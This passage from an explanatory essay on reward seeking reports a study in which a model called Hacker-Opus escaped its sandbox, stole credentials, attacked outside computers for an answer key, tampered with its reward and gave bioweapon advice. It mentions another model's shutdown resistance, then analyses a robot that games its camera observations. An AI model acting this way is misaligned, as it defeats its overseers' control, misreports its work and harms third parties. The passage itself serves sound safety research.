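Reinforcement learning on a larger scale had more serious results. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were exploitable. In simulated tests of cybersecurity skills, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' computers to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its reward function and give advice on building biological weapons when a grader rewarded this.

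The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorized attack, which suggests that the training caused Hacker-Opus's attacks. Hacker-Opus still appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or offered no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond its current task.

Hacker-Opus is evidence against Turner's expectation that trained models won't target the reward signal itself. But it would meet his definition of a reward optimizer only if it also reliably chose reward over completing the task. Its restraint in other settings is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward-seeking naturally brings a drive for survival. By contrast, Taylor and colleagues' GPT-4.1 was far less skilled at cheating but showed some resistance to shutdown. The two experiments used different models and tests,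 so we can't attribute the whole difference to the training method.

### Tampering with observations when there is no grader

A planner or an active inference agent may have no grader. But if it computes its cost or preference from its own observations, it can lower the cost or satisfy the preference by changing what it observes. In 2021 Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues analyzed this problem for reinforcement learning agents.

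Suppose the coffee robot's cost is 1 when its camera doesn't show coffee on the desk and 0 when it does. Fetching coffee fails 10% of the time because the machine is empty, so its expected cost is 0.1. Taping a photograph of a full cup in front of the camera always works, so its expected cost is 0. A robot that minimizes expected cost will choose the photograph if its world model can predict what the camera would show.

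An active inference robot with a preference of 0.99 for seeing coffee makes the same choice:

$$\text{Risk}(\text{fetch}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.99} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01} \approx 0.14$$

$$\text{Risk}(\text{photograph}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.01$$

With a preference of 0.9, fetching coffee would match the preferred distribution exactly and have a risk of 0, so the robot would leave the photograph alone. It would do so only because of the numbers chosen, just as it left its off switch on only because its preference happened to be weak.

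V-JEPA 2 also scores its plans by what its camera should show, but it is unlikely to find an elaborate trick because it plans only a short time ahead. A clone of the human drivers isn't trained to use a photograph, because none of the drivers used one. A text predictor trained on fixed data can't lower its loss by changing the text it reads.

A developer can reduce the problem by defining the cost function over the state of the world instead of the camera image. The robot's model accounts for the photograph, so it predicts that the desk behind the photograph will be empty, and the plan scores badly. This works only if the robot evaluates future states using its current model. If it scores plans by what it expects to believe later, it might choose a photograph realistic enough to make those later beliefs false.

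Friston's reply to the dark-room objection doesn't help here, because a photograph of coffee shows the robot exactly what it expects to see.
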